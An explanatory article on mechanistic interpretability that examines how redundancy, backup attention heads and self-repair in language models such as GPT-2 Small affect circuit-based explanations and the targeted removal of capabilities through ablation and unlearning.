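# Does redundancy in neural networks hinder circuit-based explanation and the targeted removal of capabilities?

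## What are circuits, and why would redundancy be a problem for them?

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's components and connections that researchers credit with producing a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process, and the network learns its capabilities from data. According to the review, understanding a model's mechanisms could help developers monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning, predict what it will do in untested situations, or edit its internals to change its behaviour.

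A network is redundant when more than one component or pathway can support the same behaviour. A researcher who removes one pathway may then see little change, and the pathway they found may not be the whole explanation. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical commentary, observes that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infers that single components reveal far less than the way they fit together. Whether that inference is sound depends on how redundancy affects an explanation, and judging that requires some detail about how these networks run.

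### From text to a next-word score

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately.

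Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts communicate. Every head and every MLP layer reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output back into it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running sum at the final position by a fixed matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next word. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the computation as a single sum, leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation:

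final sum = input vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Each component contributes directly to the final scores. It also contributes indirectly, because a head in a late layer computes its output from a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier layers. Removing an early term from the sum may therefore change the later terms too.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A network can be drawn as a graph of connected components, and a circuit is a small part of that graph. For example, *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still commonly study, as a graph with 11,611 connections. Its nodes are the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), its 12 MLP layers, the input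 and the output.

### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies indirect object identification (IOI), a behaviour simple enough to trace through GPT-2 Small from end to end. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

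The team scored the model by its logit margin, the difference between the scores (logits) it gives to the right answer and to a competing answer, here Mary's logit minus John's. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time and the margin averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure because it suits a network that works by addition. A head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name, John, by one point adds one point to the margin, whatever the other heads are doing. The effect on probability is less consistent, since a two-point rise in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

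Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence, which raises its logit. GPT-2 Small has three primary name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

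To find the name movers, the team worked backwards from the output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct route to the final scores. Few heads made much difference, and nearly all of those were in the last layers. The three name movers caused the large drops in the margin. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. When the team simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence about what the three heads do, but it doesn't show whether other heads can do the same.

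### What an ablation measures

Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the network runs. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and overwrites the component's output before the network adds it to the other components' outputs. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, *mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the component's output on another input.

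*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that projects use different replacement values, and the choice affects what an experiment removes. Zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's usual level of output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads to zero. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar and the information that a name comes next but remove which name it should be. Defenders of resampling object that both zeros and averages put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Researchers must also decide other things, such as how finely to divide the network and which token positions to overwrite. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts six decisions in all, so two results described as ablation may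 not be comparable.

Researchers nevertheless still use the method. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) used mean ablation and a margin to trace how three models, each with three to four billion parameters, label sentences after seeing a few examples.

An ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. The opposite experiment restores one component in a run where the behaviour has already broken down, to test whether that is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and a component can pass one and fail the other.

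Researchers test whole circuits in similar ways, for faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the full network's margin, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Completeness is whether the circuit contains everything that supports the behaviour, including parts that matter only after others fail. Wang and colleagues test for it by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full network. If the circuit is complete, the two should perform alike whichever of the circuit's components are removed.

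*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a simpler pair of scores. With the margin as the measure, they are:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit running − margin with everything ablated) ÷ (margin of the full network − margin with everything ablated)

completeness = (margin with only the circuit ablated − margin with everything ablated) ÷ (margin of the full network − margin with everything ablated)

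A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. A circuit can do well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports prompts on which a few neurons reproduced a model's prediction, but ablating those neurons left much of the predicted word's probability in place.

### Two components, either of which is enough

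For example, suppose a network has three components, A, B and D. Its margin is 4 if at least one of A and B is working and 0 if neither is. D has nothing to do with the task.

| Ablated | Margin left | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who ranks components by ablating them one at a time gives A and B the same score as D, and would reasonably discard all three, even though A and B are the entire mechanism. Restoring components works better here. If the researcher starts with everything ablated, putting back either A or B alone returns the margin to 4, while putting back D does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda use a similar either-or arrangement to show what single removals miss. When two components work only jointly, removing one at a time identifies both, while restoring one at a time identifies neither.

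This problem predates neural networks. A natural way to test whether something caused an effect is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that this test misses causes when several are present and each would have been enough to produce the effect alone.

Looking at only one of the circuit scores can also mislead a researcher. A circuit consisting of A alone has a faithfulness of 1, which is perfect, but a completeness of 1, the worst possible score, because removing A leaves the whole margin intact. A circuit of B alone gets the same scores. Only the circuit containing both gets the best score on each measure, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A researcher who checks only faithfulness and then prefers the smallest circuit will pick A or B more or less arbitrarily and leave out half of the mechanism.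 Wang and colleagues motivated their completeness test with a similar toy example, in which two identical circuits run in parallel.

Ablating components in pairs would reveal the redundancy in a network of three parts. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so the same approach requires testing 10,296 pairs, or 487,344 sets of three if three heads can each do the same job.

The toy example leaves out the role of later components. If A and B each added 2 points to the margin and nothing else changed, ablating either one would lower the margin by 2 points, and the researcher would see the drop. For the margin to stay the same after a single removal, later components must prevent or offset the loss. A later component that uses the signal might need only one copy of it, or later components might change their own contributions after the ablation so that part of the lost effect returns, which researchers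 call self-repair. A coarse measure such as accuracy can also hide the loss, because the model still answers "Mary" with 2 points left. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the margin for exploratory work partly for this reason.

### Forms that redundancy can take

Active duplicates are components that do the same job at the same time in the intact network. Where they write directly to the output, a researcher can measure each one's contribution in the residual stream without removing any components.

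A dormant backup is harder to spot. A backup is a component that matters little in the intact network but much more once another component has been removed. In the extreme case, it contributes nothing until that removal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component.

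A behaviour could also run through many overlapping pathways, all in ordinary use, with no clear division into a main mechanism and a spare. Quite different small sets of connections would then each be enough to produce it. Chen and colleagues insist on distinguishing this possibility from backups, because a backup is an exception that an ablation triggers, whereas overlapping pathways would be the network's normal way of working.

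Many components can contribute to a behaviour without being redundant. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, no single head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Amplifying a few of the heads that read the labels did not make up for the loss of the rest. The heads seem to combine their contributions rather than act as backups for one another, so removing any one of them should reduce the margin by roughly what that head contributes.

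### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument from redundancy against circuits contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

One problem is that redundancy makes measured importance misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that circuit discovery and the evaluation of unlearning both infer a component's contribution from the effect of ablating it. If other components make up for the loss, this method underestimates the contribution. A and B in the toy example are the extreme case, with a measured importance of zero.

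Another problem concerns the explanation as a whole, because redundancy makes a circuit incomplete or non-unique. It is incomplete if the researcher has found A and missed B, and non-unique if A alone and B alone pass the same tests and nothing favours either. Chen and colleagues argue that most work on circuits has assumed, largely without saying so, that each behaviour has one mechanism or nearly one. Without that assumption, a researcher who has found a circuit for the IOI task cannot call it *the* circuit.

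The claim that matters most in practice is that redundancy lets a capability survive targeted removal. Unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability but keeps the rest (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers usually specify a "forget" set of data whose influence should be removed and a "retain" set on which performance should stay the same (*ConceptGuard*, 2026).

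Circuits can guide the removal of a behaviour with little damage to the rest of the model. Li and colleagues ablated 12 of GPT-2 Small's 11,611 connections. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic text from the model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) used circuit attribution, which scores how much each connection matters, to guide the removal of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. But Li and colleagues also pointed out that circuit discovery usually looks for one path through the network that is sufficient for the behaviour, while removal requires a cut across every such path. In a network without redundancy, breaking the one path is enough. In the toy example, A is a sufficient path, but removing the behaviour requires cutting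 both A and B.

None of these claims implies the others. Even if ablating single components gives misleading results, a researcher who tests components in combination may still find a complete circuit. A method that retrains many weights at once may disable all of a behaviour's circuits, even if there are a dozen, without anyone having identified them. A capability may also survive attempted removal for reasons that have little to do with redundancy, for instance because the unlearning method hid the knowledge instead of erasing it.

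## What happens inside a language model when one of its parts is removed?

Real language models often show self-repair after an ablation. Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 while checking their IOI circuit for missing heads. Later teams found it in larger models and on ordinary text, and traced it to several mechanisms. Researchers still disagree about whether any component becomes active when another fails, or whether the ablation only exposes a response that was already there.

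### The backup name movers

Each type of head in the IOI circuit has several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any. The model could still do the task, and its margin fell by only about 5%. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads now writing the right name to the output. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

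The eight backups behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four acted much like name movers, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the compensation in more detail. On their prompts, the intact model had a margin of 2.57, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the components worked independently, that ratio would be about 1.

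The backups' direct contribution to the margin, which excludes their effects through later components, rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the ablation. To test whether the rise mattered, the team ablated the name movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their intact-model values. The margin fell by about 0.85, which is 0.57 more than the 0.28 it fell when the backups could respond.

The backups already added 0.57 to the margin before any ablation. Their response grew as the team ablated more of the name movers, while that of comparable random heads stayed flat. Gong and colleagues used this growth as the basis for a search method called conditional co-ablation, which looks for components that matter more once a chosen set is removed.

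### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Dropout favours networks that still work with parts missing, so it could produce backups.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

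For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would have done. One would expect at least that much damage, because later layers also lose an input they might need. The team therefore compared every later layer's contribution before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers almost unchanged, but attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

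The MLP layers changed as well. Many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth, so an ablation still had a detectable effect.

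Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Almost all of that compensation came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, and very little came from attention layers promoting it more. The image of a hydra growing new heads therefore fits only part of what McGrath and colleagues found.

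They used a toy model to separate what they call erasure from self-repair. The model's output is the sum of what an early component and a later component write, and the early component normally writes x. In erasure, the later component cancels whatever the early one writes, so the output is zero whether or not the early component is working. In self-repair, the later component writes nothing while the early one works and writes x when it fails, so the output is always x. Ablating the early component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but the later component supplies a replacement only in self-repair.

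### Single heads on ordinary text

These results came from narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) instead ablated one attention head at a time while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its training data. They also tested other sizes of Pythia and models from the GPT-2 and Llama families.

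They defined self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct contribution

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Without self-repair, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In every model family that Rushing and Nanda tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely even for the same head. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case the model predicted the correct token better without the head. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution was a poor predictor of how much the ablation would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded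 that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

They were less worried about what this meant for finding circuits. A researcher looking for a circuit has to decide which heads matter, not exactly how much each one matters. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. But a borderline head could fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, and on narrow tasks the repair may be complete.

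### Heads that suppress a repeated word

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced part of the IOI self-repair to two heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had noticed that heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name, and had called them negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does something similar on all kinds of text:

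1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. What remained preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Copy suppression is useful in the intact model because it stops the model from repeating words too confidently, and it does not require a damaged network.

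Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the prediction weakens, so the negative heads lower the logit by less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads.

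The backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending to a name less when the name movers copy it and more when the name movers are missing. Because the backups raise the logit of whatever they attend to, they then add more to the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of the signal through which the name movers influence where both kinds of head attend, and the backups seem to respond to something other than the predicted word itself.

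### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in last-layer heads, which in some models have no later head or MLP layer to compensate for them. In those models, the only step left before the model computes the logits is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the final running sum by a number proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the sum, the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows.

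Write S for the scaling number in the intact model and S′ for the number after the ablation. If no other component changes, then:

new logit = (S ÷ S′) × (old logit + change in the head's direct contribution)

For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 15, ablating the head would leave 14.5. If the ablation also makes S ÷ S′ equal to 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

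Ablations tend to shorten the sum of the components' outputs because the output of a head that strongly promotes the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the other outputs. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text shortened the sum on 91% of those tokens, and setting the output to zero shortened it on all of them.

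Rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Rescaling applies the same factor to every token's logit, so on its own it leaves their ranking essentially unchanged. It can therefore make a head look less important than it is, but it can't restore a correct answer that the model lost when the head was removed.

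It also doesn't explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling numbers at their values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effect.

### Neurons that oppose an earlier head

McGrath and colleagues had observed whole MLP layers lowering the logit of the leading answer. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a small number of neurons. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction it caused, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Because the early component directly contributed x, the model appears to have repaired 0.7x, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

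A single neuron can account for a noticeable part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For a head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

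Copy suppression and anti-erasure both explain repair as opposition that disappears when the component that triggered it is removed. Neither explains why another head can take over the removed head's job. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by *iterative inference*, in which each refines the answer represented in the running sum. On this account, the first capable head makes a refinement, and the changed sum keeps later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates that head, the sum stays unrefined until the next capable head, which makes the refinement instead.

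To support this hypothesis, they gave the backup heads in the IOI circuit the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. But they also note that some basic kinds of heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups. The hypothesis therefore describes at most some of a model's components.

### Partial doses instead of deletion

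When part of a model is removed, a later component might switch on in response, or it might always respond in proportion to the earlier signal. Comparing only the intact and ablated models cannot show which is happening. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues tried to find out by changing the signal in steps.

Researchers studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models classified statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that had the same wording except for one fact. In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the model's answer, and called them the core.

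A core neuron has one activation (its output strength) on a statement and another on the statement's partner. Ahmad and colleagues place any value v that a researcher might impose on the neuron on a dose scale:

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, so it no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one. A dose of −1 gives it the activation it has on the partner statement, which fully reverses its signal.

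The scale shows why ordinary ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes its signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 ÷ (−4) = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its original size and pushes the model hard towards the wrong verdict, even if the researcher only meant to remove the signal.

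Mean ablation can also give a dose far from zero. The dose averages close to 0 over a balanced set of statements, but in some pairs it was as far as 5.1 units from zero. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this variation causes much of the apparent noise in self-repair. It may explain some of the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's results, although Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments on ordinary text.

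### The dose law

At each dose, the team measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced the component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between doses of −1 and 1, they describe the result with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the margin. The slope γ is the component's response to the core's signal, and *own* is its contribution when the core carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if γ is negative, because it opposes the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on.

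Two hypothetical counterweights show how a fixed response can resemble a switch. Both have γ = −3, but one has own = 1 and the other has own = 3.

| Dose λ | Contribution if own = 1 | Contribution if own = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −2 | 0 |
| ½ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 1 | 3 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 4 | 6 |

With own = 1, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component itself hasn't changed, since own and γ are the same in every row and only the signal reaching it differs. The change from negative to positive can still look like the component is compensating for the loss.

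With own = 3, the component contributes nothing in the intact model because its two terms cancel exactly. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would mistake it for a dormant backup. Testing at half dose would reveal the error, because a component that responds in proportion to the dose already shows half its full change.

In the real data, one neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model comes close to this. Its fitted values are own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so the neuron contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at a dose of 0.

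Altogether, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that come after the core, most of them single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

To test the line, the team fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then took measurements at the half doses in between. The line predicted between 65% and 91% of the variation there, depending on the model. It would not normally fit so well if a component stayed off until the signal fell below some level and then jumped.

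LayerNorm played almost no part here. In the three components the team checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the measurements it acted against the change. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because they deleted heads, which tends to shorten the running sum, whereas swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their bound does not apply to deletion.

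### The backup heads on the dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the IOI circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the heads and described their roles. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names in each sentence to make the pairs. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond, and seven of those followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that the team lists as backup name movers.

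Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. Two of the heads that did not fit barely responded. The last head that did not fit was 11.10, the other negative head, whose response curved. It receives the core's signal largely through 10.7, and when the team controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, its response became a straight line.

This fits well with the earlier measurements. Gong and colleagues found that the backups already contributed to the margin before any ablation, and that their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers influence where later heads attend. Ahmad and colleagues add that the strength of a head's response correlates with how closely its query weights, which help determine where it attends, align with the name movers' output. With only ten heads,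 this evidence is suggestive at most, but it makes a gradual shift of attention more plausible than a mechanism that switches on only after ablation.

Other work suggests that parts of larger models commonly counteract each other even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream while models process normal text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly cancel what the layer just before it had added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. This pattern was absent early in training and emerged later.

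They then scaled one layer's output up and down before the next layer read it, and the next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often switched from opposing the missing contribution to writing in the same direction, most strongly in the earlier layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this reversal may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state it would never normally reach. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI results.

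### How far the dose law reaches

The main evidence for the dose law comes from a single task, a true-or-false verdict that the team reads from one token. The results may differ for longer answers, in which the model can recover from an error several words later. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 components in advance, selecting those whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The count of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence of how common each type is in a model as a whole.

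The straight line is also an approximation. A curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. So the experiment shows that the response is gradual, but not that it is linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits most components. Some ordinary ablations fall in that range.

The law also doesn't cover a component that has no response to the core in the intact model and starts working only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such components could exist. They have shown that many apparent cases of switching on are gradual responses, but not that all of them are. They also leave open whether the same couplings explain why behaviours partly recover after unlearning.

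### What this means for removing a behaviour

Whether the backups switched on or had been responding all along makes no difference to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. Either way, GPT-2 Small keeps 2.29 of its 2.57 points of margin without the name movers and usually still answers "Mary".

If the components that keep the behaviour going respond gradually, a researcher might find them before removing anything, by weakening the target slightly and seeing which contributions rise. The researcher can also use the weights to make a rough shortlist. In each of the four larger models, components whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, although alignment did not distinguish counterweights from relays. Neither check would find a truly dormant backup, so the researcher would have to remove the target first and then search again.

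It matters even more whether a component supplies the answer or only stops opposing it. In Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure example, removing the early component also removes the subtraction of 0.7x. There is no second source of the answer, and any margin that remains was already coming from elsewhere. The IOI backups, by contrast, copy the right name themselves, so removing the behaviour requires disabling them too.

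The *own* term in the dose law helps tell these cases apart. At a dose of 0, the core no longer distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, so a component that still supports the right answer must get its information by another route. None of the four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one from each model, supports the right answer at that dose. The Gemma neuron, for example, contributes about −0.85 in the intact model and −0.20 at a dose of 0. It begins to support the original verdict only once the core's signal has been partly reversed.

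Deleting such a neuron along with the core would be counterproductive, since the neuron still counteracts the behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in the intact IOI circuit, where replacing the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the margin. Removing every component that seems to compensate could therefore leave the behaviour stronger than removing only some of them.

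## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Backup heads are consistent with a behaviour having a single circuit with spare parts. Several teams have looked for quite different circuits for the same behaviour that each pass the usual tests on their own, which would not fit that picture.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can in a network with a handful of neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on simple logical functions, including XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

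To work out what each circuit might be computing, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit each neuron's activations on all the inputs. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, giving 45,543 explanations across all the circuits.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. To test a proposed match between the algorithm and the neurons, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly. These included matches for both algorithms, so the team could not determine from the test which one the network used.

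As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four functions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also reports that wider layers have more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a single circuit.

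These results may reflect the tasks more than neural networks in general. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few inputs on which a circuit could fail. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But they could not search the much wider earlier layers, and telling two digits apart is still an easy task.

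### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small. They drew the model as a graph with about 32,500 connections, which is finer than the graph with 11,611 because it treats the query, key and value inputs of each attention head separately. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there.

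Their search method gives each connection an adjustable probability of being kept. It changes these probabilities to reduce a total penalty, which rises if the circuit makes errors, uses many connections, or leaves out parts that could do the task without it. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues added a further penalty for reusing its connections:

total penalty = errors + a × size + b × incompleteness + c × overlap

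overlap penalty = sum of the probabilities of keeping each connection in the earlier circuit ÷ number of connections in the graph

The weights a, b and c determine how much each term counts. The team usually tested a circuit by setting every connection outside it to zero, so that the circuit had to do the task alone. They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

On the IOI task, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The two circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, which tested grammar and the completion of Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and the circuits were at least 91% accurate.

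The low overlap is partly due to the penalty. When the team ran the search twice without the penalty, from different random starting points, the two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. But the finding that accurate circuits with little overlap exist still holds.

Repeating the penalised search 20 times gave circuits with an average of 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers have been finding one of many possible mechanisms each time, and that the model's computation is spread over all of these mechanisms.

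Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC, a common method that tests connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, produced different circuits when the team changed only the order in which it examined heads within a layer. A faster method that estimates these effects from gradients gave different circuits when the team changed the names in the sentences.

### The argument from subset sums

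Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that alternative circuits should be common. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the model's outputs on the test prompts, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. There are far more possible circuits than noticeably different sums, so many circuits must have almost the same effect.

Suppose a circuit contains s connections, and a researcher measures D numbers, such as the margin on each of D prompts. Let B be the most that one connection can change any of these numbers, and let δ be the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore. Each total then lies between −sB and sB. If one divides that range into steps of size δ, the number of distinguishable results is at most:

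K = (2sB ÷ δ + 1)^D

Here, 2sB ÷ δ is rounded up to a whole number. If there are more than K possible circuits of size s, at least two of them must give results within δ of each other. If there are enough circuits per distinguishable result, at least one such pair must also have little overlap.

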